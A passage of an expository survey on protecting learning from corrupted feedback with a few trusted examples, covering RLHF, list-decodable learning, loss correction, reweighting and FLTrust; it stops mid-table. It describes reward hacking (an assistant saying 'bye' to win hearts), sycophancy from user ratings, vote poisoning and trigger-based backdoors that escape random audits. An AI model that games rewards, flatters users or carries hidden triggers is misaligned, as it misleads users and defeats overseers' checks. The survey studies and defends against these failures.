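# How far a few trusted examples can protect learning from corrupted large-scale feedback

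## The problem: a small set that can be trusted and a large one that cannot

Machine learning projects often have a few examples that someone has checked carefully and many thousands that nobody has checked. Learning from partially trusted data is the part of machine learning that deals with this imbalance. The problem is older than chatbots, and *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) describes it for image and text classifiers, whose bad labels can come from automatic labelling, non-expert labelling or deliberate poisoning. The paper also points out that most projects already have some reliable labels, because testing requires them. Language models have widened the imbalance, since the companies that run them collect huge numbers of user reactions but few expert judgments. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this mix of likes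 and clicks that users give in passing and a few labels that come from expert audits or repeated annotation.

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant. Its experts have checked 100 answers and corrected them where necessary, so for each of those prompts the company has a good answer and knows what rating the original deserved. It also has 100,000 ratings from users, each a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer. Some of these users tapped without reading, some prefer flattery to accuracy, and a few work for someone who wants the assistant to recommend a particular product. The company does not know which ratings came from whom.

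The 100 checked answers are the trusted set, of size k, and the 100,000 ratings are the untrusted set, of size n. The honest fraction, α, is the share of the untrusted set that comes from the source the company wants to learn from, here the users who read the answer and judged it on its quality. If 80,000 ratings come from such users, α is 0.8. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study this setting in *Learning from Untrusted Data* and assume nothing about the other (1 − α)n points. (Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, use α for the unreliable share instead.) α depends on where the ratings come from, not on whether they are correct. If 12,000 ratings come from people who tap at random, about 6,000 of them will be right by luck, but none of the 12,000 belongs to the honest fraction.

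We are also assuming that the small set can be trusted. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined part of a public collection of human choices between pairs of chatbot answers. It attributes 28% of the disagreement among its annotators to the subjectivity of the question, 29% to different criteria, 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, and little to carelessness. The company's 100 answers are therefore right by its experts' criteria, and they reflect any blind spot those experts share.

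### From ratings to behaviour

In reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), a language model is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action or output a probability. For a chat assistant, the action is a whole answer. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it with a smaller amount of further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers. SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, which is learning a policy by predicting a demonstrator's actions.

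Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds people's judgments to the training process. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a three-step recipe from around the time of ChatGPT's release. Developers first fine-tune the base model on roughly 10,000 examples. Then they train a second model, the reward model, on people's choices between rival answers to roughly 100,000 prompts. Finally, the first model answers another set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Newer recipes have many more stages. The company in the example would train its reward model on the 100,000 thumb ratings.

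The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. The true reward is the quality that the score stands in for, which nobody can measure on every answer. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which a proxy is unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper proved that, across all possible policies, this holds only if the proxy is a rescaled copy of the true reward or one of the two rewards is constant. Every reward model that a company could actually build is therefore hackable in principle.

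Developers limit the damage with regularization, which means penalties and restrictions that keep training from going to extremes. RLHF usually penalizes the model for departing from a fixed reference policy, most often the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. An anchor is any term or step in training that pulls the model toward the trusted examples. The usual RLHF penalty is an anchor only if the reference policy reflects trusted behaviour.

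### Four kinds of corruption

Feedback goes wrong in four ways that need different remedies: random label errors, a consistent bias, deliberately planted examples, and a reward that is accurate on ordinary outputs but wrong on those that optimization produces.

Random label errors are the mildest kind of corruption. Yeh and colleagues found a case in which a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the annotator preferred a reply about board games to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. Random errors like this mostly cancel out. Suppose every rating has a 20% chance of flipping, whatever the answer. An answer that 90% of careful readers like then gets a thumbs-up 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and one that 60% like gets a thumbs-up 56% of the time. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, but the better answer still ranks higher, and more ratings make that order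 more certain.

Random errors cancel out less reliably when there are few ratings. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) replaced 10% of 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, with random votes. Of three models tracked, one fell from 36th place to 41st, one rose from 39th to 34th and one stayed where it was. The three together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, so each model's original rank was already based on little data.

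A more serious difficulty is that error rates differ from answer to answer. Pan and colleagues give each answer two rates, the chance that a good answer gets a bad rating and the chance that a bad one gets a good rating, and note that noisy ratings alone are generally not enough to determine either. Suppose 60% of the ratings on some type of answer are thumbs-up. It could be that 60% of the answers are good and users make no mistakes, that all of them are good and users wrongly reject 40%, or that all of them are bad and users wrongly approve 60%. More ratings would not distinguish these possibilities, but a handful of expert checks on that type of answer would.

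When the same fault keeps misleading users, their errors no longer cancel out and become a consistent bias. More data from the same people then only gives a more precise measurement of the wrong quantity. Hosking and Blunsom (2023) had models write answers that varied in assertiveness and found that an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors human raters perceived (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*).

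OpenAI encountered this kind of bias in its own product. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to its GPT-4o model, trained in part on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the new signals together had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Because the update combined several changes, it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Before the launch, tests with a small share of users had looked good, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the many casual judgments from users than to the few careful ones from experts, which turned out to be right.

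Planted examples differ from bias because someone chooses them for their effect. When Zhao and colleagues gave the 10% of votes to an attacker who always backed one model, that model climbed to 29th place, whereas random votes had pushed it down to 41st. An attacker does not need special access. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's prompts and votes can change a feedback-trained model for everybody.

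A backdoor is the hardest planted behaviour to notice because it appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. The company's assistant might recommend the attacker's product only when a question contains a certain phrase, and behave well on everything else, including every test the company runs. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) distinguishes attacks that change the labels of the planted examples from "clean-label" attacks, in which every label is correct, so checking labels does not catch them. A small attack can also escape a random audit. If 100 of the 100,000 ratings are planted, α can be as high as 0.999, and an expert audit of 100 ratings picked at random has only about a 10% chance of including a planted one.

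A reward can go wrong even if α is 1. Suppose all 100,000 users were honest and careful, and the reward model scores ordinary answers accurately. Training then searches for whatever scores highest, which leads to answers unlike any that a user ever rated. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars move among human drivers. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but when the researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the policy they started from. The paper defines reward hacking as what happens when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This is narrower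 than the everyday sense of the term, since it requires actual harm. Later work, such as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), has kept this definition.

A milder case comes from Meta's chat assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart, a "Love" reaction, on an answer. Across ten versions of the assistant that nobody had directly optimized for hearts, the predicted and actual changes in heart rates had a correlation of 0.95. When they then optimized for hearts, the heaviest weighting raised hearts by 28% but lowered the helpfulness score by 16%. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said goodbye at every turn. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so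 messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to earn one. The reward model still predicted hearts correctly, but the link between a heart and a good answer had weakened, and the ten versions not optimized for hearts had given no sign that this would happen.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Because this last failure sets in as a policy leaves ordinary outputs behind, developers need a measure of departure. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x, it is

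$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{x} P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, but it is not a distance in the usual sense, because swapping P and Q can change its value.

Suppose the reference policy Q ends 1% of its answers with "bye" and the trained policy P ends 50% of them that way. Then

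- KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61 nats
- KL(Q‖P) = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

The average in KL(P‖Q) is weighted by the first distribution, so it is large when the trained policy P often produces outputs that the reference policy Q rarely produces. If the reference policy never produced "bye", KL(P‖Q) would be infinite, while KL(Q‖P) would be only ln 2, about 0.69 nats. RLHF normally subtracts a multiple of KL(P‖Q) from the reward.

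### Two baselines

A method that combines the two sets has to beat two simpler procedures. One is to train on the trusted set alone, which for the company means 100 uncontaminated examples. The other is to train on everything without distinction, in which case the checked answers make up 0.1% of the data and the users in effect determine what the model learns. Each is also a way to spend a budget. Charikar and colleagues observe that the same money may buy either a small accurate dataset or a large unreliable one.

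Which baseline is stronger depends on k and on the corruption. Hendrycks and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and averaged the error over corruption strengths from zero to total. With 2,500 trusted images, training on those alone gave 39.6% error. Adding the untrusted images lowered the error to 31.9% when wrong labels were spread at random over the classes, but raised it to 53.3% when the corruption turned each class into one particular other class. With 12,500 trusted images, training on those alone gave 17.4% error, while training on everything gave 32.7% under the random corruption and 52.7% under the other. These averages include strengths at which every untrusted label has been through the corruption, which makes training on everything look worse. Even 2,500 trusted images is 25 times as many as the company has.

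### Ways to use the trusted set

Developers can use trusted examples before, during or after training on the untrusted set. In what Charikar and colleagues named the semi-verified model, an algorithm extracts a short list of candidate answers from the untrusted data, and the learner uses the trusted examples to pick the right one. Trusted examples can also reveal the error rates of the untrusted labels, so that the learner can correct, down-weight or discard those labels. Demonstrations can supply the reference policy, and a KL penalty then keeps the trained policy near trusted behaviour. An imitation term on the trusted answers can run alongside the reward throughout training. Developers can also train on a few demonstrations first, so that reinforcement learning starts from a policy that weak labels are good enough to improve. Weak labels are cheap labels from a less capable or less careful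 source that is right more often than chance. Developers can mix trusted examples into fine-tuning data that may be harmful. If the model already has a backdoor, they can try to remove it with further training on clean examples.

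## Choosing between rival answers with a few verified examples

Suppose the company asks users to score one answer out of ten. 50,000 scores cluster around 5, and another 50,000 cluster around 8 with the same spread. One cluster comes from careful readers and the other from people with an interest in the result. The company can't tell from the scores which is which, and collecting more would only make both clusters sharper. Charikar and colleagues use a shifted copy of this kind to explain why learning looks impossible once α falls to one half. A smaller α gives an attacker room for more copies. At α = 0.2, the data can contain five equally convincing clusters, four of them fake.

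Even so, the scores have narrowed the possible answers to two, or to five. List-decodable learning, which Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced in 2008, builds on this by having the algorithm return a short list of answers instead of a single one. A problem is (m, ε)-list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within error ε of the truth. The list doesn't indicate which answer that is. In the semi-verified model, the learner also gets k verified points, which must come from the same distribution as the honest part of the untrusted set, and returns one answer. In the example, a few scores from readers the company trusts would show whether 5 or 8 is right.

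A solution to either problem yields a solution to the other. Given m candidates, about log m verified points are enough to pick a good one. Conversely, suppose a method can learn from k verified points. Draw k points at random from the untrusted set and treat them as verified. All of them are honest with probability α^k, so roughly (1/α)^k such draws will probably include one that is entirely honest. Running the method on every draw gives a list of candidates that probably includes a good one. At α = 0.2, the list has about 125 candidates for k = 3 and nearly 10 million for k = 10. A list that long is impractical, but the argument is useful for proving limits. If every adequate list for a problem must be enormous, no method can solve that problem with only a few verified points.

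### How many verified examples the choice takes

Suppose the company does not know which users to believe, so it trains ten reward models, each on the ratings of a different group of users. Each model predicts whether an answer deserves a thumbs-up. The best model is wrong on 10% of answers, and every other model is wrong on at least 40%. The company runs all ten on k checked answers and keeps the one with the fewest errors. It wants at most a 5% chance of keeping a model other than the best.

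Compare the best model with a single rival. For each checked answer, let D be 1 if only the rival is wrong, −1 if only the best model is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The mean of D is at least 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The rival can tie or win only if the average of D over the k answers is zero or less, which is at least 0.3 below its mean. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that happens. For k independent quantities, each lying in an interval of width w, the chance that their average falls t or more below its mean is at most exp(−2kt²/w²). Here w = 2 and t = 0.3, so

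$$\Pr(\text{rival ties or wins})\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2k(0.3)^2}{2^2}\right)=e^{-0.045k}$$

There are m − 1 rivals, and the chance that at least one of them ties or wins is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The company therefore needs

$$(m-1)\,e^{-0.045k}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{or}\qquad k\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\big((m-1)/0.05\big)}{0.045}$$

For 10 candidates the right-hand side is 115.4, so 116 checked answers suffice. For 100 candidates it is 168.7, so 169 suffice, and for 1,000 candidates 221 suffice. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates raises this number by a little over 50. With the 100 checked answers the company has, the chance of a wrong choice among 10 models is at most 10%.

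The count is much more sensitive to the gap between the best candidate and the rest. For a gap g, the 0.045 in the formula becomes g²/2. If the rivals were wrong on 15% of answers instead of 40%, choosing among ten would take 4,155 checked answers, although a wrong choice would also do less harm. Hoeffding's inequality can also overstate the number needed. In the original example, about 30 checked answers would be enough for ten candidates if the models' errors were independent of one another. These figures assume that the company fixed its candidates before looking at the checked answers. If it keeps adjusting the models until one does well on those 100 answers, it is in effect choosing from a far longer list of candidates.

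### How good a list the untrusted data can give

The calculation took for granted that one of the ten candidates was good. Whether an algorithm can guarantee this is the harder part of the theory, and researchers have studied it most closely for estimating an average. Each data point is a list of d numbers, and the goal is the average of the honest points. Charikar and colleagues assume that the honest points have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. Given at least about d/α points, their algorithm returns a list whose length is of order 1/α, with one entry whose distance from the true average is of order

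$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

This is σ/√α up to a logarithm. If α is at least 0.51, a single candidate is enough.

The error bound does not depend on the dimension d. If d is 10,000, α is 0.1 and the honest points vary by σ in each direction, the bound is about 5.5σ, times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The average of k trusted points alone would be off by about σ√(d/k), which is 10σ for k = 100. A large dataset can therefore be worth having even if most of it is bad. However, σ measures the spread in the widest direction, so strong disagreement among honest users about one thing weakens the guarantee for everything else.

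An attacker can't completely hide the honest average, because bad data that move the estimate a lot look different from the honest data and can be separated out. The paper proves this with a counting argument. A group of at least αn points is stable if the average of any subset of at least α²n/2 of its points is within ε of the group's average. The honest points form a stable group, after removing a few stragglers, when their spread is limited. Suppose we collect stable groups one by one, each sharing at most α²n/2 points with any earlier group, until no more exist. Because the groups are large and overlap so little, there can be at most 2/α of them, so an attacker, who has to build entire rival groups to obscure the honest average, has only enough data for a few. The honest group must share at least α²n/2 points with one of the collected groups, since otherwise we could have added it to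 the collection. The average of the shared points is within ε of both groups' averages, so those two averages are within 2ε of each other.

Searching through all groups would take exponential time. A practical algorithm instead gives every data point its own estimate and requires all the estimates to lie in one small ellipsoid, so a bad point can affect the honest estimates only by stretching the ellipsoid. The algorithm then checks whether an average of many other points' estimates would fit each point nearly as well as its own estimate does. Honest points usually pass because many other points are like them. The algorithm reduces the weight of points that fail and starts again, much like common reweighting methods in machine learning.

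Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, later proved that an error of order σ/√α is essentially the best possible if one assumes only a limit on the variance. If the honest points follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction), the best error for a list of moderate length is of order σ√log(1/α). At α = 0.01 this lowers the error from 10σ to about 2.1σ, again before constants. Their algorithm comes close to that optimum by using higher powers of the data, where a small group of distant points stands out more. The running time rises steeply as the powers increase, and they give evidence that a broad class of algorithms cannot avoid this. The list cannot be much shorter than 1/α, because the data may consist of 1/α equal clusters, each of which could be the honest one.

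A longer list can be more accurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that for Gaussian data with a known variance of 1 in every direction, a long enough list can bring the error down to any chosen ε. The logarithm of the length L that this takes is of order

$$\frac{\ln^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

and they proved that no algorithm can manage with a substantially shorter list. They select from the list in pairs. For two candidates that are far enough apart, they project the verified points onto the line between them and see which side of the midpoint the average falls on. A candidate that wins all its contests is close to the truth. About log(L)/ε² verified points suffice, whatever the dimension.

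If the unspecified constants were all 1, then α = 0.25 and ε = 0.5 would give a list of about 2,200 candidates and require only 31 verified points. But the required size of the untrusted set grows exponentially with the list length L, so this example would need about e^2,200 untrusted points, more than anyone could ever collect.

The small number of verified points also depends on knowing the exact shape of the honest data. Using the argument about long lists, Charikar and colleagues showed that a learner who knows the data are Gaussian, but has only an upper limit on their spread, needs at least (d − 2)/log₂(1/α) verified points to get the error below roughly a quarter of σ√log(1/α). With d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, an error below 0.3σ requires at least 3,010 verified points, however large the untrusted set. Averaging trusted points alone would require about 111,000 for the same error. Using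 the trusted points only to choose from a list also may not be the best way to combine the two sets. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) treats the semi-verified model as a special case of data with varying reliability, and identifies the mixing of cleaner and noisier points as the main difficulty.

### Crowds in which most workers are unreliable

The company's actual task is to sort good answers from bad ones, and the general theorem of Charikar and colleagues helps little with this. For a standard linear classifier, it gives a bound on the excess loss of order 1/√α, which is at least 1. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives even odds has a loss of only 0.69. Stronger results for this kind of task also rely on knowing which judgments came from the same person.

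Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider a large set of items, each either good or bad, and reviewers who each judge r items chosen at random. A share α of the reviewers is reliable, and each of their judgments is wrong independently with probability at most p, where p is below one half. The others may answer arbitrarily or conspire. The learner also knows the true value of k randomly chosen items. With enough reviewers, it can recover all but a small share ε of the values whenever

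$$\alpha>\frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

k depends on r, ε and the acceptable chance of failure, but not on the number of items. If everyone judges ten items and reliable reviewers make no mistakes, slightly more than one reliable reviewer in 1,024 is enough. If reliable reviewers err 10% of the time, that share rises to one in 357.

The case r = 2 with no mistakes shows where the threshold comes from. A reviewer can give two items any of four pairs of verdicts. If both items are good, reliable reviewers always give "good, good". If exactly a quarter of reviewers are reliable, the rest can split equally among the other three pairs. Every pair is then equally common, and the reviews contain no information. If more than a quarter are reliable, the true pair always gets more than a quarter of the reviews. At least one other pair must then get less than a quarter, and the learner can rule it out.

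Ruling out "first good, second bad" means that if the first item is good, so is the second. For any given item, one of its two possible values would settle at least half of the other items through the pairs that include it. The algorithm first guesses that every item has its less informative value, then checks this guess on a few randomly chosen verified items. If the guess is right for all of them, it is probably right for nearly all items. If it is wrong for one, that item has the more informative value, which settles at least half of the others. The algorithm then repeats the procedure on the remaining items. For larger r, it works similarly with groups of r items.

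The number of reviewers must grow roughly as the number of items to the power r. For 1,000 items and r = 10, that is around 10^30 reviewers, so the limit of one in 1,024 holds only in principle. Earlier work by Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), which Meister and Valiant summarize, needs only about as many reviewers as items, but each reviewer must judge on the order of 1/(ε⁴α³) items. At α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, that is 1.25 million items per reviewer, ignoring constant factors. In Meister and Valiant's method, if each user rates only one answer, r is 1 and α must exceed one half even when honest users never err. To tolerate a dishonest majority with this method, the company would have to collect several ratings from each user and keep them linked.

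Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, avoid needing an enormous crowd by letting the learner choose who labels each example. The learner sends the same example to many workers and can also ask a trusted expert. Suppose a share α of the workers are honest, and each of them errs on any example with probability at most η. A wrong label can then win the support of at most about 1 − (1 − η)α of the pool, because the remaining workers are honest and right. If agreement is higher than that, the learner accepts the majority's label. If it is lower, the learner asks the expert and drops every worker who was wrong, which removes a sizeable part of the pool whichever side was right. The number of expert questions depends on α but not on how many examples the task needs, and the method works even if 80% of workers are adversarial. However, the condition on honest workers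 is strict, since η must be below α/16. With 80% adversaries, an honest worker must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time, and people rating chatbot answers are unlikely to be that accurate.

### Where the guarantee stops

All of these results require the verified examples to represent the target task. Suppose 10% of the company's questions are medical and its experts checked only medical answers. One reward model is wrong on 10% of medical answers and 40% of the others, or 37% overall. A second is wrong on 40% of medical answers and 10% of the others, or 13% overall. With 116 checked medical answers, the company will almost certainly choose the first model even though it is worse overall, and checking more medical answers would only make the company more confident in that choice.

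The untrusted data must also include some honest feedback. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that untrusted data cannot reduce the need for trusted data without some assumption about the untrusted data. If none of the ten groups of users rated answers on their quality, the company's list has no good entry, and the selection procedure returns the least bad one. If that entry is wrong on 40 of 100 checked answers, this is evidence that the whole list is poor.

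Verified examples give no such warning when two candidates agree on all of them and differ elsewhere. Meister and Valiant give a case in which the reviews leave many nearly identical solutions, and telling them apart would require verifying a fixed share of all the items. This is why their theorem allows a share ε of errors. A random sample can miss a rare disagreement, just as a random audit can miss a few planted ratings. If two reward models disagree on 0.1% of answers, the company would need to check about 3,000 random answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one on which they disagree. Such a disagreement does little damage when questions arrive at random, but an attacker can ask those rare questions deliberately. With a backdoor, the clean and corrupted models may agree on every input without the trigger, and then no number of ordinary verified examples can distinguish them.

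## Correcting, weighting and discarding untrusted data

So far the company has used its checked answers to choose among finished models. It can also use them during training, to decide how much each user rating should count. If users approve bad answers too readily, the company can correct for that, and it can give less weight to ratings that pull the model away from what the experts want, or ignore them.

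### Estimating how users err

Gold Loss Correction, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, assumes that labelling mistakes follow a pattern. The corruption matrix C describes it: the entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. The learner first trains a classifier to predict the untrusted labels, mistakes included. It then runs this classifier on the trusted examples and averages the predictions for each true class:

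$$\hat C_{ij}=\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{x\in A_i}\hat p(\text{label}=j\mid x)$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of trusted examples of class i. Finally, the learner trains a new classifier on both the trusted and untrusted data. It compares the classifier's output directly with the label on trusted examples, but on untrusted ones it first uses C to turn the prediction of the true class into a prediction of the label a user would give.

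Suppose 60 of the company's 100 checked answers are good and 40 are bad. The first model, which has learned to predict ratings, gives the good answers an average 90% chance of a thumbs-up and the bad ones 40%. Then

$$\hat C=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

with good answers in the top row and thumbs-up in the left column. If the second model gives an answer a probability p of being good, it expects a thumbs-up with probability 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.5p. For a type of answer that gets a thumbs-up 55% of the time, the best fit is p = 0.3. A model that took the ratings at face value would have considered such answers slightly more good than bad.

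The estimate needs few trusted examples because it consists of only two unknown averages. Predictions between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so an average over 40 answers has a standard error of at most 0.08. Averaging probabilities matters because if the first model gave every good answer a 70% chance of a thumbs-up, counting its most likely label would put the matrix entry at 100% instead of 70%. Hendrycks and colleagues tried counting labels this way and found the resulting estimates highly biased.

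For the company's reward model, though, a single matrix would change little. Reward models are mainly used to rank answers, and because 0.4 + 0.5p rises with p, answers that get more thumbs-up still rank higher after the correction. Suppose users approve 70% of bad answers that flatter them and 10% of bad answers that don't, and the two kinds are equally common. The matrix contains only the average, 40%. The model would then give flattering bad answers p = 0.6, still rating them more likely good than bad. The company could estimate a separate matrix for each kind of answer, but with ten kinds it would have only about four bad answers of each kind to estimate the approval rate from, and the standard error could reach 0.25.

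The method also assumes that, once the input is known, the true class gives no further information about the label. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this reasonable because labelers usually can't see the true answer. The assumption always holds if the input determines the true class, but it fails when users know something that the text doesn't show. For example, a set of programming answers might look alike to the model even though only half of them work. Users run the code and rate every answer correctly, so the true matrix has no errors. The first model can't tell the answers apart and predicts a 50% chance of a thumbs-up for each. Every entry of the estimated matrix is therefore 0.5, and the correction treats the perfect ratings as uninformative.

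On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 trusted images, 5% of the total, Gold Loss Correction had an error of 6.6%, averaged over all corruption strengths, when the corrupted labels in each class were all changed to the same wrong class. Training on the trusted images alone gave an error of 39.6%, and training on everything without correction gave 53.3%. If every cat is labelled "dog", a few trusted images are enough to map the label back to "cat", so the method can succeed even when nearly every label is wrong.

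The trusted images barely helped against random errors. Forward, an earlier method that estimates C from the untrusted labels alone, had an error of 9.1%, compared with 9.0% for Gold Loss Correction. Under the class-to-class corruption, Forward's error was 38.6%. The pattern was similar on photographs of house numbers with a trusted share of only 0.1%, the same as the company's. Gold Loss Correction reduced the error from 51.0% to 19.4% under the class-to-class corruption, but only from 25.5% to 24.4% under random errors.

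The gains were smaller when the mistakes came from an actual labeller. Hendrycks and colleagues took labels from a half-trained classifier that was right 40% of the time. The correction lowered the error from 28.3% to 26.9% with 500 trusted images, and from 27.1% to 21.9% with 2,500. On a million clothing pictures from online shops, with 50,000 trusted labels, it reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for Forward. Forward's gains on reward models have also been modest. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) compared it with no correction on preference data with flipped labels. Forward lowered the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.080 on one dataset. On another, the best correction of this family lowered it from 0.089 to 0.073.

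### Weighting examples by their gradients

Another approach leaves the labels unchanged and adjusts how much weight each example gets in training. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) uses gradients to set these weights. An example's gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the model's loss on that example rises fastest, and a training step moves the opposite way. If an untrusted example and the trusted set have similar gradients, a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other.

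Let $g_i$ be the gradient of untrusted example i and $g_v$ the average gradient over the trusted examples. A step of size η with weights $\varepsilon_i$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\sum_i\varepsilon_i g_i$, so the trusted loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\sum_i \varepsilon_i\, g_v\cdot g_i$$

Raising the weight of example i therefore lowers the trusted loss if $g_v\cdot g_i$ is positive. The method sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

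$$w_i=\frac{\max(0,\;g_v\cdot g_i)}{\sum_j \max(0,\;g_v\cdot g_j)}$$

The method weights each untrusted example by the dot product of its gradient with the trusted gradient, setting negative products to zero and scaling the rest to sum to 1. For a model with two parameters, suppose the trusted gradient is (2, 1) and three untrusted examples have gradients (1, 1), (3, −1) and (−1, −2). The products are 3, 5 and −4, so the weights are 3/8, 5/8 and 0. If every product in a batch is negative, all the weights are zero. The method recomputes the weights at every step, and training takes about three times as long as usual.

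Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly.

| Method | Errors spread over all classes, 1,000 trusted images | All errors in one class, 100 trusted images |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted images only | 46.6 | 15.9 |
| Untrusted images only | 68.0 | 59.5 |
| Untrusted images, then fine-tuning on trusted ones | 78.7 | 82.8 |
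| Random weights | 86.1 | 69.5 |
| Gradient-based weights | 86.9 | 86.7 |

Random weights use no trusted data, yet they did surprisingly well, nearly matching the gradient-based weights when errors were spread over all classes. Ren and colleagues suspect that varying the weights at random keeps the network from memorizing wrong labels. When all the errors went into one class, random weights fell far behind, and the trusted images made a difference. But a simpler method, stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the same 100 trusted images, came close to the gradient-based weights, with 85.2% accuracy.

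The method needed few trusted images. With only 15 across all ten classes, accuracy fell by about two percentage points, and using more than 100 brought no further improvement. Fine-tuning performed poorly with 15 images and matched the method only with around 1,000. The model learns little directly from so few images; they mostly guide how it uses the other data.

Hendrycks and colleagues got much worse results when they ran the weighting method themselves. With 5% trusted images on CIFAR-10, its error was 21.9% under the class-to-class corruption, compared with 6.6% for their own method. Under random errors it was 30.5%, hardly better than the 31.9% from no correction. One likely reason is that their averages include corruption strengths at which nearly all labels are wrong. Weighting can reduce a wrong label's influence but can't infer the right label from it, so at those strengths it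 has few correct labels to learn from.

### Judging contributors instead of examples

A company may never see the untrusted examples. In federated learning, many contributors, such as phones, keep their data and send a server only the change that their data would make to a shared model. A malicious contributor can send any change it likes. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server about 100 trusted examples of its own. In each round the server computes an update $g_0$ from these examples and gives contributor i a trust score based on the angle between $g_0$ and the contributor's update $g_i$:

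$$TS_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i\cdot g_0}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

The server then stretches or shrinks every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes their average, weighted by trust score:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

An update in the same direction as the server's has a score of 1, one at 60 degrees to it has 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more has 0. The rescaling keeps a contributor from gaining influence by sending a very large update.

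On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the contributors malicious, FLTrust had an error of 20% under an attack that Cao and colleagues designed to defeat it. Plain averaging had an error of 16% with no attackers, but under the same attack, it and three older defences had errors between 58% and 90%. FLTrust remained effective on this dataset even with 60% of contributors malicious. The older defences look for outliers among the updates, which works only while honest contributors determine what a typical update looks like.

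Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one by one in a test on handwritten digits. The full method had an error of 5% to 6%, while training on the 100 trusted images alone gave 21%. When negative scores counted as negative weights, several attacks raised the error to 90%. Without the rescaling, one attack raised it to 94%. An attack also raised it to 94% when the server's own update was included in the average with a score of 1, which shows the risk of using the 100 examples to train the model as well as to score the contributors.

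A theorem also shows that FLTrust's final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one, for any number of malicious contributors. The proof assumes that the loss function has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks, and that the trusted set comes from the same distribution as the contributors' data. The bound grows roughly with √(d/k), where d is the number of parameters and k the number of trusted examples. With 270,000 parameters and 100 examples, √(d/k) is about 52, so the guarantee is very weak and the support for FLTrust comes from the experiments.

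In those experiments the trusted set first matched the overall data. Cao and colleagues then drew a growing share of its 100 images from one class. On CIFAR-10, with 10% as the unbiased share, the error rates were:

| Share of trusted images from one class | No attack | Flipped labels | Attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
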